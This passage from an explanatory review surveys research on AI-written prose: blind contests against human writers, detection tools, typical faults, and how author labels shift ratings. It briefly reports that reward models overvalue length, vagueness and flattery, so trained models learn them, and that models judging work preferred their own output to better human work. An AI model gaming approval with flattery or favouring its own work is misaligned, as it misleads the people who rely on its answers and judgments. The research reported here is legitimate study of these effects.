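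The two sides also had different preparation. The human writers received 20 excerpts and a description of the style, as the prompted models did, but fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as prompting. A writer who had spent a year reading everything by the author might also have done better, but could not have been hired to do that for $75. Comparing people with prompted models is the fairer test of skill because both had the same information, and in that comparison the experts preferred the people by a wide margin. The comparison with fine-tuned models is more useful to a publisher, who only wants to know what writing it can get and at what price.

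Chakrabarty and colleagues found that some passages from the fine-tuned models also reused phrases from the imitated author's books. Such phrases made up 10.2% of the Kazuo Ishiguro imitation, but less than 4% for half of the authors and none for five of them. This is too little to explain the models' success, though a few of the phrases that readers admired may have been the author's own.

The most serious limit of this contest is that it didn't test invention. The brief specified who was in the scene, what happened and in what order, all taken from a passage that a celebrated author had already published, so the contestants only had to find the words. *StoryScope*, which compared human and AI stories written from more than 10,000 prompts, suggests that this spared the models their weak point. After its researchers had edited the stories to remove differences of style, a program using only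 the narrative choices could still tell the AI stories from the human ones with a score of about 94 out of 100. The brief had fixed those same choices in advance, so a model could win this contest and still have nothing interesting to write about on its own.

The question about quality also conflicts with the task of imitating an author. One general reader complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were "so unbearably long", but Wallace was famous for long sentences. A reader who dislikes them will rate the better imitation as the worse piece of writing, and this must explain some of the general readers' choices.

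### Two papers, one experiment

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports the same experiment as the larger paper, so it does not independently confirm the results. The writers (28), passages and expert judges are the same, but there are 131 general readers instead of 516. The main percentages differ because Chakrabarty and Dhillon count the majority verdict of the three experts who judged each pair. By this count, experts preferred the human text in 82.7% of the pairs with prompted AI, and the AI text in 62.2% of the pairs with fine-tuned AI.

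Majority voting usually makes a preference look stronger. If each of three judges independently picks the human passage 73% of the time, at least two of them will pick it about 82% of the time. The increase is smaller for experts who often agree than for independent ones. Even so, the 82.7% is a majority-vote figure and isn't directly comparable with the 58% from the larger paper.

The two papers also differ on whether experts and general readers still have different preferences after fine-tuning. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference, with the AI winning 62.2% of pairs among experts and 68.9% among general readers. The larger paper found a clear difference. These results are compatible, because 90 majority verdicts per group are too few to detect a seven-point gap, and the larger paper had many more judgments. Chakrabarty and Dhillon's result does not show, as they suggest,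 that fine-tuning makes AI writing indistinguishable even to trained writers, because nobody asked the judges which passage was the AI's. A reader may well prefer a passage even if she could tell that an AI wrote it.

The companion paper adds hour-long interviews with 21 of the 28 writers about their choices, held a few weeks after the judging. One said they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have chosen the easier passage over the more unusual one. Another was "pretty horrified" because they had expected to be able to recognise AI writing. Several attributed the result to the amount of text the models were trained on, or to a model's ability to write polished sentences at the first attempt, while people have to revise.

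Chakrabarty and Dhillon conclude that the discovery shook the writers' confidence in their own taste, but the way they prepared the interviews probably added to the doubt. Before each interview, they sent the writer 15 pairs of passages. In ten, a judge had preferred the AI's passage to that writer's own, and in the other five, the writer had preferred an AI passage to a colleague's. Most people would doubt their judgment after seeing 15 AI wins in a row, and the interviews can't show how the writers would have felt after a representative sample.

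### Detectors and cost

Chakrabarty and colleagues also ran all the passages through two AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a model wrote a text. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and one of the 30 fine-tuned passages (3%). GPTZero flagged 91% of the prompted passages and none of the fine-tuned ones. Neither flagged any human passage.

The more confidently Pangram marked a prompted passage as AI, the less likely experts were to choose it. After fine-tuning, this link mostly disappeared. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning removing the habits, especially clichés, that make AI prose detectable and that experts dislike. But cliché density accounted for only 16.4% of the link between detection and dislike in the prompted passages, and all three measured style features together accounted for about a quarter. Also, nearly every fine-tuned passage scored as human, so the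 scores varied too little to show much of a link with anything. Fine-tuning did change something that experts cared about, but most of what it changed remains unidentified.

Detection has improved since then. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that the strongest general models, when asked whether AI wrote a text, do about as well as a newer version of Pangram. Two of them, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, could also name the company behind 98% of the texts written by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. That test used stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models. A model tuned to write like one novelist is harder to identify, because the tuning replaces the style that identifies the company.

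The writers in the experiment would charge $25,000 for 100,000 words, about the length of a novel. Fine-tuning a model on one author's works and generating the same number of words costs between $25 and $276, a saving of 99.7% at the median price. Chakrabarty and colleagues point out that this leaves out the work of steering the model and editing its output into a book. That work could easily cost more than the fine-tuning and generation. The book would be as long as more than 220 of the experiment's passages, and its parts would have to fit together.

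### The New York Times quiz

In March 2026 The New York Times published a quiz that showed readers pairs of passages, one by a human and one by AI, and asked which they liked better. For each of five kinds of writing, Times journalists had asked Claude Opus 4.5 to pick a strong existing piece and then write its own version in its own voice. Chakrabarty and colleagues, who treat the quiz as independent support for their findings, report that more than 86,000 people took part and 54% preferred the AI text.

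*[Hot take] Problems with AI prose*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, lists the shares for each pair:

| Human passage | Chose the human passage | Chose Claude's |
|---|---|---|
| Cormac McCarthy, *Blood Meridian* | 50% | 50% |
| Ursula K. Le Guin, *A Wizard of Earthsea* | 51% | 49% |
| Carl Sagan, *The Demon-Haunted World* | 35% | 65% |
| Hilary Mantel, *Wolf Hall* | 56% | 44% |
| Elizabeth Bishop, "The Fish" | 52% | 48% |

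By these figures, Claude's overall lead comes entirely from the science writing passage. In the other four pairs combined, the human writers are slightly ahead. The shares also shifted while the quiz was online. In *I might not be human, after all*, a blogger who took the quiz when it was new reported majorities for the AI in four of the five pairs, one as high as 69%. Quiz takers were self-selected, and the mix evidently changed from day to day.

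The AI faced far stronger writers here than in the imitation experiment, which makes a near-tie more impressive, but the quiz is harder to interpret in other ways. Its title asked whether AI or humans write better, so readers knew that each pair contained one AI passage, and some presumably voted for whichever one they took to be human. Others would have recognised a passage. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post by a reader who chose the human passage three times out of five, points out that one of the samples is easy to recognise for anyone who reads modern American poetry. Both effects would tend to raise the human share of the vote.

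Each passage is well under 100 words, however, which favors Claude. McCarthy's and Mantel's sentences come from long novels and depend on what surrounds them, while Claude wrote its versions to stand alone at that length. One commenter on the LessWrong post preferred Claude's science passage because Sagan's suffered from being cut to a few sentences and made a claim without the argument for it. The same commenter thought Claude's fantasy passage, in which a fever that healers bring down rises again somewhere else, made no sense. The post's author preferred the human passage every time and was baffled that so many people did not.

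The quiz gives some support to the finding that general readers like prompted AI text about as well as good human writing. It cannot support the more striking finding about fine-tuning, because Claude wrote in its own voice and had no extra training on these authors.

### Longer works and newer models

None of these contests involved a whole book. The longest texts were Farrell's stories, at up to 1,800 words. A reader of a 450-word passage can judge sentences, voice and imagery, but not whether a character changes for a reason or whether the ending resolves what the opening set up. Chakrabarty and colleagues defend the short format because a novelist must sustain voice and quality on every page, which they say makes a single page a fair test. They also wrote that the models of the time could not keep a long narrative coherent on their own, but eventually would.

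There is some evidence from the book trade that long AI text can get past professional readers. In March 2026 the publisher Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an analysis attributed about 78% of it to AI. According to *StoryScope*, it was the first commercially published novel to be cancelled over such allegations. If the estimate is right, a mostly AI-written novel had satisfied a major publisher's editors. That would show that the book was good enough to sell, but not how it would have fared against a rival manuscript in a blind reading.

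The models are also old. GPT-3.5 wrote the poems and the German stories, and GPT-4o wrote the Italian ones. The newest model in any of these contests is Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has since replaced several times. Age probably matters least for the general readers' verdict, because obsolete models already did well with them. It matters more for the experts' rejection of prompted text. Newer models may have closed that gap, or they may have kept the same habits if their makers mostly train them to please general users. Avid readers still preferred human translators in the 2026 translation experiment, which is a reason not to assume the gap has closed, though translating a novel is different from writing one.

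### Informative prose

There is more recent evidence about factual writing, and current models do badly in it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, has been testing whether models can do its staff's work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes 11 tasks that range from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. Graders mark each result against a rubric, a list of what good work should contain, and hold it to the standards they would apply to a colleague. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the marks on average.

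A second round in November covered newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged the highest, at 82%, and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. In the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

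This is only partly a test of writing. Some of the tasks produce no prose, and a score of 82% does not mean the sentences were 82% as good as a person's. A draft with clear sentences loses marks if its analysis is wrong. Still, in a research article the choice of what to report is part of the writing, and a fluent article that makes its main result hard to find poorly serves a reader who wants to learn something. If truth and new information are the standard, the faults Hong describes are faults of the text.

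The grading also differs from a blind comparison, in which readers choose between two articles without knowing who wrote them. It measures models against what Epoch expects of its staff, who know the organisation and its earlier work. Many published articles by people would presumably fail the same standard. A general reader might well prefer the model's draft to Epoch's own, since she would not know which finding the model had missed.

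Hong found that the models were poor judges too, preferring their own output to better work by people. A researcher who asks a model to choose between her draft and its own therefore can't rely on the answer as a second opinion.

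## The faults readers find in AI prose

Blind contests show which text readers prefer, but little about why. Critics of AI prose do give reasons, mostly cliché, padding, vagueness, stock sentences, sameness or error. Some of these faults would spoil anyone's writing, while others are only signs that a machine wrote the text.

### The complaints

The most detailed list comes from *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), in which 18 people trained in creative writing edited 1,057 paragraphs by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They sorted their 8,035 changes by the fault each one fixed. The most common faults were awkward wording (28%), poor sentence structure (20%), needless explanation (18%) and cliché (17%), in similar proportions for all three models. The editors knew that the paragraphs came from AI, so they may have looked harder for faults than they would have in human writing.

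A cliché is a phrase that has lost its force through overuse, as in this invented sentence: "Her heart pounded like a drum as the weight of the past pressed down on her." In the editing study, the word "unspoken" appeared in about 15% of the paragraphs, and all three models overused some of the same words.

Padding tells readers what they already know. In "Maria left her key on the table and closed the door behind her. She was leaving, and nothing would ever be the same," the second sentence only explains the first. In *StoryScope*, narrators explained the theme outright in 77% of the AI stories and 52% of the human ones. The newest models also draw nearly the opposite complaint. Clark and colleagues (2026), cited in *Frontier models need only one text*, found that leading models share a dense style that people find harder to read.

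Some vague sentences look precise. "The reform improved outcomes across several key dimensions, particularly in underserved areas" sounds like a finding, but a reader can't tell which outcomes improved, by how much, or where. This is worse than ordinary vagueness because it is harder to notice.

Stock sentence patterns include the contrast that denies something nobody said ("The bakery didn't just sell bread. It sold belonging") and the habitual list of three. *Why Do Writers Still Underestimate LLMs?*, an essay on the independent writer Gwern's website, criticizes a rhythm of statement and negation that exhausts the reader even when each line is clever.

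Someone who asks an AI for several stories may get similar plots and narrators who sound alike. For example, a clockmaker, a beekeeper and a ferryman might each lose a wife, find an old letter and forgive themselves at dawn. In *StoryScope*, 79% of the AI stories had no subplots, compared with 57% of the human ones. The AI stories conveyed emotion through bodily sensations, such as a tightening chest, 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the human stories.

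A confident error is a false statement written in the same tone as a true one. The sentence "In 1987 the Danish economist Karen Holm showed that free buses cut traffic by 31%" reads well, but it is a confident error if no such economist existed. Models differ in this respect. *Frontier models need only one text* asked leading models to explain how they recognised each company's writing. They described Google's Gemini as inventing named sources and quotations in news articles, and OpenAI's GPT models as more inclined to admit gaps.

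### Where the faults may come from

A language model generates likely words, so it often produces phrases that thousands of writers have already used, which probably accounts for some of the clichés. The later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot also matters, and much of it relies on human approval. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers often train a second program, a reward model, to predict these choices, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

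If people choose long or impressive-sounding answers a little too often, the language model learns to produce them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) studied this problem by having a model rewrite answers so that they touched on many aspects of a question without giving detail on any. It found that reward models overvalued vagueness, along with length, jargon and flattery.

Training on approval can also turn a mild majority taste into a nearly universal habit. Suppose that a model writes a familiar opening and an unusual one equally often, and that 60% of raters prefer the familiar one. The odds in its favour are 0.6 / 0.4, or 1.5 to 1. In the standard theory of this training, the ideal result is a model that writes the two openings with these odds:

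new odds = 1.5^(1/β)

Here β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behavior. If β is 1, the familiar opening appears 60% of the time, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. If β is 0.1, the odds become 1.5¹⁰, about 58 to 1, and the familiar opening appears 98% of the time, even though four in ten raters wanted the other one.

Researchers have measured a narrowing of this kind. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, review studies in which preference training greatly reduced the variety of a model's output, and others in which raters favoured familiar content. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in more than 94% of calls.

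The narrowing can extend to people who write with a model's help. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes how Padmakumar and He (2023) compared argumentative essays that people wrote alone, with a raw model, or with a version of it trained on human feedback. The essays written with the feedback-trained model varied less in content from one author to the next.

Some habits come from the examples in a model's training, while others come from raters' tastes. *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* (2026) found that half of 20,000 AI-written stories contained a lighthouse, and that a keeper called Elias often appeared in them. It traced the pattern to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one openly available model.

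Gwern's essay argues that if companies have trained their chatbots to be bland, dull output sets only a lower limit on what the underlying models could write. The contest in which fine-tuning on an author's books reversed the experts' preference is good evidence for that. But the essay also infers that the underlying model must be "much better". A lower limit can't show how much better the model is, or whether it would write well without a great author to copy.

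### Faults and tells

A fault makes a text worse even for a reader who doesn't know its source, while a tell only reveals the source. Naming a heroine Elara is a tell because several models often use that name, but it doesn't make the story worse for a reader who has never seen the name before.

Two questions help separate faults from tells, the features that merely suggest AI wrote a text. Does the feature bother readers who don't know who wrote the text, and do they object just as much when a person wrote it? For padding, the answer to both is yes, since editors were cutting it from people's drafts long before chatbots. An editor who accepts a dash in a colleague's article but cuts it from one she believes is AI-written is reacting to a tell.

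Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, tried to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality AI content. Three professional copy-editors marked bad passages in news articles, some written by people and some by models. Between any two editors, 64% to 80% of the marked passages overlapped. They agreed less about whether a whole text was slop. Agreement was only fair to moderate on the news articles, and close to chance when short AI answers to questions were included. The editors also found slop in human articles, so much of what they objected to was not specific to AI writing. The features that best predicted the label were irrelevance, thin content and an unsuitable tone.

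Confident errors are a problem for this way of sorting. The invented Danish economist doesn't bother blind readers, because they don't notice that she doesn't exist, but she still makes the article worse. A fair version of the test would give blind readers the results of a fact-check before they judge.

A tell can also become a fault through repetition. A contrast like the one about bread and belonging is tolerable once, but a reader who has seen forty of them this week may have good reason to dislike the next one, whoever wrote it. If repetition is her complaint, she should tire of such contrasts in human articles too, which the second question is meant to test.

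In the imitation contest, experts tended to dislike the passages that a detector flagged, but the density of clichés accounted for only a small part of this link. Either the experts were responding to faults that nobody has yet measured, or they recognised the AI passages and marked them down for that.

### Whether critics confirm themselves

Some critics say AI writing is easy to spot and always bad. Defenders of AI writing worry that these critics never find out when they have liked an AI text or mistaken a human text for AI.

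Suppose that a reader sees 100 articles in a month. AI wrote 40 of them, 20 good and 20 bad. People wrote the other 60, 45 good and 15 bad. She blames AI for every bad article and assumes people wrote the good ones, so she concludes that AI wrote 35 articles, all bad, and people wrote 65, all good. She never learns that AI wrote 20 of the good articles and people wrote 15 of the bad ones, so the next month she is more certain that AI writes badly.

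Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, had five admissions officers at an American master's programme rate essays and guess whether AI had written them. If the detector GPTZero was right, about 30% of the essays they took for human were AI-written, and about 30% of those they suspected were written by people. The officers gave lower ratings to the essays they suspected.

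Public accusations that a text is AI-written are seldom clearly resolved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), which studies Amazon reviews that accuse books of being AI-written, leaves open whether the reviewers recognised AI or imagined it. In May 2026 the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize faced the same accusation. The literary magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it and was widely mocked for doing so. *Frontier models need only one text* reports that the author was cleared of misconduct.

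### Who can tell

General readers have trouble telling AI writing from human writing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* cites six experiments in which 4,600 people tried to identify AI-written self-descriptions and were right 50% to 52% of the time. In another study, training raised people's accuracy only to about 55%. Loth and colleagues found that participants could not reliably pick out machine-written news, and that their accuracy fell after about 30 judgments as they tired.

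People who write with AI every day are far better at recognizing AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired nine freelancers to read English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles.

Four of the freelancers rarely or never used AI for writing. They caught 57% of the AI articles but also mistook 52% of the human ones for AI, so they did little better than guessing. Their average confidence was 4 out of 5. The other five used AI heavily for writing. On the same 60 articles, they caught 93% of the AI ones and mistook about 4% of the human ones for AI. They then judged 240 more, including some that a model had paraphrased or had written with instructions to avoid signs of AI. Over all 300 articles, their majority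 vote was wrong once.

This answers part of the worry, because the researchers knew who had written each article and could check the five readers' judgments. The readers judged even the good AI articles correctly, without training or feedback.

Five people is a small group, though, and the skill may not carry over to every model. One of the five caught nearly all the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the ones o1-pro had written to avoid detection. Those articles used slang and contractions, which this reader took as signs of a person. When the group mistook human writing for AI writing, it was often because the writer had used words like "delve" and "crucial".

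Recognising AI prose also doesn't prove that a reader judges it fairly. The five readers mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations and originality in 24%. One of them noticed names, which help identify GPT-4o's articles because 63% contained an Emily or a Sarah, but such a name doesn't make an article worse.

Software now detects AI writing more reliably than most people do. *Frontier models need only one text* tested detectors on more than 36,000 documents, and Pangram 4.1 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of the wholly AI-written ones. Of 9,687 English texts written by people, Pangram flagged none and Gemini flagged one. Two of the paper's authors work for Pangram's maker and for Google DeepMind, but independent checks of detectors also found few or no false positives. Isley and colleagues ran GPTZero on essays from the three admissions cycles before applicants could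 have used ChatGPT, and it flagged virtually none. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), GPTZero and Pangram both classified all 200 human texts correctly.

Accuracy is lower on other kinds of text. When a model had rewritten or polished a person's draft, the best general models detected this about 80% of the time. Gemini's flag rate rose to 0.5% on recent news articles that Pangram considered human, though some of the flagged articles may really be AI-written. Detectors also disagree. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero and an older version of Pangram gave different verdicts on 118 of 1,000 articles, and in 108 of these only Pangram flagged possible AI use. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that both tools tend to give higher scores to papers with more long words and academic vocabulary. Text from a fine-tuned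 model can escape detection almost entirely, as it did in the imitation contest.

The reliability of a flag depends on these rates. Suppose AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 submissions and a detector catches 97% of the AI texts. If it falsely flags one human text in 10,000, it will make 970 correct flags and about one false one. If it falsely flags 0.5% of human texts, it will make 45 false flags, so about one flag in 23 will be wrong.

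A critic who fears that she is confirming what she already believes about AI prose can now run a detector on the last hundred articles she admired and count how many it flags as AI-written.

### The fault that no single text has

A pattern that is harmless in one text can become tiresome across a million. Readers have no reason to object to "intricate" in one scientific abstract, but *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026) reports that the word's use in papers on AI, biology, statistics and medicine has risen well above its earlier trend, as has the use of "crucial" and "pivotal".

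In an early experiment on this problem, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some writers ideas from a generative AI system before they wrote a story. According to *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026), people judged these stories more creative individually, but the stories were also more alike. The loss of variety was a fault in the collection rather than in any one story, and no single writer could have prevented it by refusing the AI's ideas.

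A blind comparison of two texts can't detect this kind of fault. Researchers would have to give each reader two batches, say twenty stories by AI and twenty by people, and ask which batch she would rather keep reading.

Mozo Quesada and colleagues found a simple way to measure it. They had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages and calculated the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories would share a first name:

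chance of a shared name = Σ c(c − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here N is the number of characters, c is the number with a particular name, and the sum runs over all the names. With no special instructions, the average was 7.3%, about what a model would score if it picked evenly from a list of 14 names.

Forbidding the overused names led the models to overuse others, and the share of names that real people have fell by more than half. It worked much better to have the model write each story with blanks for the names and then suggest five sets of names to fill them. A program chose among the sets, avoiding names that the model had already used often. The chance of a shared name fell to 0.4%, as if the list had grown to 250, and the names stayed nearly as natural as before. The blanks and the five suggestions alone cut the chance by 89% on average, and keeping a record of the names already used brought the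 cut to 95%. So the models could produce other names when asked for several sets but otherwise repeated a few, as one would expect if their training had narrowed what they write.

Varied plots are harder to get from AI models. *StoryScope* compared six stories for each prompt, one by a human and five by AI, and the human story made the most unusual narrative choices 58% of the time, compared with the 17% expected by chance. Part of that gap comes from the study's design, since the human stories came from many authors whom anthology editors had already selected, while each model wrote more than 10,000 stories. But much of the AI fiction that people now read also comes from a few models writing for millions of people.

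Human writers repeat themselves too. Romance novels mostly end happily, and readers buy them partly for that reason. Sameness is a fault only for a reader who wants variety, such as a teacher marking sixty essays. Her complaint is fair even if she can't point to anything wrong in a given essay.

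## How ratings change when only the named author changes

In experiments that change only the named author, people tend to rate a text lower if they believe AI wrote it. The drop is small on average and occurs whether a person or a model wrote the text. Researchers agree much less about its cause.

### Sixteen experiments by one team

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports 16 experiments on creative writing with 27,491 participants. In 15 of them, everyone read a poem or a short piece of prose by ChatGPT. The researchers told some participants that AI had written it and others that a person had. In most experiments this person was just "a participant in a prior study", so no famous name raised the ratings of the text labelled as human, as one may have done in Porter and Machery's poetry study.

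The AI label lowered ratings by 6.2% on average, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, a news item from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. On a seven-point scale, that would turn a 5 into about 4.7. The magazine's reader in the invented case lowered her rating from eight to five, a drop of 37.5%, or about six times the average. Readers like her may still be fairly common, since the average drop would be about 6% if one person in six reacted as strongly as she did and the other five ignored the label. Each participant saw a text under only one label, so the experiments can't show how much any one person would have changed a rating.

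Raj and colleagues then looked for conditions that would change the size of the drop:

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the drop |
|---|---|
| First-person or third-person narrator | Signs of a larger drop for first-person texts on some ratings, but not consistently |
| Human, animal, alien or robot characters | Smaller for aliens in one experiment, but not in the next |
| Asking for a judgment of artistry or of objective quality | None |
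| Having people first read an article about AI's emotional or cognitive abilities | None |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and a picture | Larger drop in one experiment, no change in three later ones |
| Describing the AI as a tool, or the text as a person's work with AI help | About the same drop as for AI alone |

The results for aliens and for the AI with a name and a picture were each statistically significant once. With so many tests, a few significant results will turn up by chance, and the researchers had to run similar experiments again to learn that these two were unreliable.

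In the sixteenth experiment, 1,572 people read one of five stories, presumably written by people without AI, that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.39 points, and so did a label that credited a person using an AI model. The drop therefore doesn't depend on the text being machine-written or mediocre.

None of the 16 experiments compared AI text with human text, so the 6.2% drop doesn't measure how well AI writes. The data are also getting old, since the last experiment was in June 2024. Raj and colleagues leave open whether the drop will last as AI writing becomes more common.

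### Changing the author and the label separately

Sears and Weisberg used the two-by-two design, which crosses the actual author with the stated one. In the journal version of *Bot or not*, published in 2026, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three written by people and three by ChatGPT on similar themes.

Readers rated AI-written stories as better and more absorbing than human-written ones, but they gave stories lower ratings on both measures when they were labelled as AI. AI stories labelled as human received the highest ratings, according to The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, a news agency report. This is what one would expect if the two effects simply add up.

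The label effect is better supported than the text effect because every story appeared under both labels and so served as its own control. The text effect is based on only three stories of each kind.

An earlier team found that the text itself affected ratings in the opposite direction. University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024) describes experiments by Haoran Chu, a professor of public relations, and a colleague. The researchers wrote in Down To Earth, an Indian magazine, that their roughly 2,000 participants generally found the human stories more absorbing than ChatGPT's, whichever label a story carried. As in the other study, the AI label made a story less appealing, whoever had written it.

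About 900 other people guessed who had written Sears and Weisberg's stories, and overall they did no better than chance. Those who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about fiction did not. This fits Russell and colleagues' findings about heavy users of AI.

### Choosing between two labelled texts

Haverals and Martin asked 556 people to choose between human and GPT-4 versions of the same anecdote. The human versions came from an English translation of *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book in which the French writer Raymond Queneau tells a dull story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. The researchers chose 30 of these versions and had GPT-4 retell the story in the same styles. Participants saw the passages in pairs and picked the one that better matched the named style, such as Cockney or science fiction. Some saw no author labels, some saw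 true ones, and some saw the two labels swapped.

*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2024) used the same three conditions for more practical writing. Paid online workers made 16,200 judgments, comparing Wikipedia introductions with versions an AI had rephrased for readability, human summaries of news articles with AI summaries, and persuasive paragraphs by people with ones by AI.

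The table shows how often the judges chose the AI text. The last column is the measure that Haverals and Martin call attribution bias.

| Judges and task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Swapped minus true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haverals and Martin: people, literary style | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Haverals and Martin: 13 AI models, literary style | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
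| Zhu and colleagues: people, rephrasing | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, summaries | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Zhu and colleagues: people, persuasion | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

The last column combines two changes, because swapping the labels takes the AI label off the AI text and puts it on the human one. Among the people judging Queneau, the AI text lost 7.5 points with true labels and gained 6.2 with swapped labels, compared with no labels. The 7.5-point loss measures the effect of honest labelling on AI text.

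The human label in that experiment also named Queneau and his translator. Some of the shift may therefore come from respect for a published author, although many participants had probably never heard of Queneau.

Zhu and colleagues found shifts more than twice as large, perhaps because their pairs were much harder to tell apart. Two versions of one Wikipedia paragraph differ little in readability, so a worker who must pick one may go by the label, the most obvious difference. The texts based on Queneau often differ a great deal, so readers have less reason to rely on a label. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

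In Zhu and colleagues' unlabelled condition, workers had to guess which text was human before choosing the one they preferred, and their guesses and preferences were related, so this condition was not entirely neutral either.

The AI judges in the table responded to labels more strongly than people did. They also had to explain their choices, and Haverals and Martin found that the same feature could count for a passage under one label and against it under the other. In a further test, 14 models judged texts written by all 14, and the average shift was 25.8 points. The models probably learned this from human writing about AI, as Haverals and Martin suggest, but that doesn't explain why their shift was larger than people's.

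### An experiment that found no clear drop

In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare had 300 Americans each rate one of two stories of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A line above the story named the author as "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer" or as the AI system Claude, or was left out. After exclusions, 254 people remained. The average of four ratings on a seven-point scale was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

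This result is consistent with the 16 experiments. A drop of 6.2% from 4.72 would be 0.29 points. Given how much the ratings varied and how many readers there were, the data are compatible with anything from a drop of about 0.64 to a rise of about 0.24. The study had about 80 readers under each label and would have needed around 370 to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of 0.29.

The averages also combined readers with different attitudes to AI. People with a low opinion of AI were more willing to recommend a story under the human label than under the AI label, but people with a high opinion of AI showed no such difference. In a sample with many enthusiasts, the average label effect can be close to zero even though many readers rate stories lower under the AI label. Raj and colleagues found no consistent differences by demographic group or by familiarity with AI tools, which is compatible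 with this result because someone can know AI well and dislike it.

Of the original 300 people, 43 couldn't recall the stated author, although the label had appeared immediately above the story. The researchers excluded them, as planned. Readers who overlook a label outside an experiment presumably don't respond to it, so a small note on a website may have less effect than a label in a laboratory.

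### Assumed effort and authenticity

One possible cause of the drop is that people value work more when they think it took effort, and assume that AI text took almost none. Todasco and Cesare asked readers how long the story had taken to write. The typical estimate was 148 minutes under the human label, 75 with no label and 6 under the AI label. Readers who guessed longer times also tended to enjoy the story more.

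To see whether assumed effort accounts for a label's effect, researchers use a method called mediation analysis. It splits the total effect into a part that works through the assumed writing time and a remainder:

total effect = (effect of the label on assumed time × effect of assumed time on enjoyment) + direct effect

For the story *Firefly Summer*, the AI label changed enjoyment by −0.61 points through readers' assumptions about writing time and by +0.05 directly, a total drop of about 0.56. For *The Endless Summer*, the figures were −0.99 and +1.11, a total of +0.11. Taken literally, readers enjoyed that story less because they assumed the AI had written it quickly, but the label's direct effect raised their enjoyment by slightly more.

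Perhaps some readers were impressed that a machine could do so well in a few minutes. But the analysis assumes that guesses about writing time affect enjoyment, and enjoyment may also affect the guesses, because someone who likes a story may guess that it took longer to write. The method would then exaggerate the loss through assumed time. Since the ratings fix the total effect, the estimate of the direct effect would be too high by the same amount. Similarly, in some of Raj and colleagues' experiments, the AI label appeared to raise ratings once they accounted for perceived effort.

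Raj and colleagues favour authenticity as the explanation for the lower ratings. In every experiment where they measured it, participants thought the text was less authentic under the AI label, and the drop in ratings was no longer significant once the analysis controlled for this.

This evidence is weaker than it may seem. No experiment changed how authentic a text seemed without also changing the label, so here too it is unclear whether seeming inauthentic lowered the ratings or the reverse. "Inauthentic" may also be close to a restatement of the label. Someone could call a poem about grief inauthentic just because they heard that a machine wrote it, and the measure would then only redescribe the drop. Several other measures, including how well the author seemed to understand human feelings and how much participants liked the author, also accounted for the drop in some experiments.

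Zhu and colleagues suspect that "human ego" explains the drop in ratings, meaning that people don't want to give up their creative superiority to machines. Raj and colleagues tested a related idea in two experiments by asking participants how much AI threatened their sense of who they were. The threat they reported did not account for the drop.

### Low expectations, or a preference for people

Another explanation is that people expect AI to write badly, so they may skim or notice faults they would otherwise pass over. Weisberg told the press that "we assume creative writing requires uniquely human qualities", and that this leads people to underestimate AI. In an earlier experiment, Messingschlager and Appel (2022) found that readers were less absorbed in a story when it was credited to AI, but that the effect was smaller for science fiction, where readers may expect machines to do better.

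Raj and colleagues had participants read about AI's impressive emotional or cognitive abilities before judging a text, but naming AI as the author lowered ratings by just as much. This suggests that low expectations don't fully explain the drop, though a single article may be too weak to change how people read.

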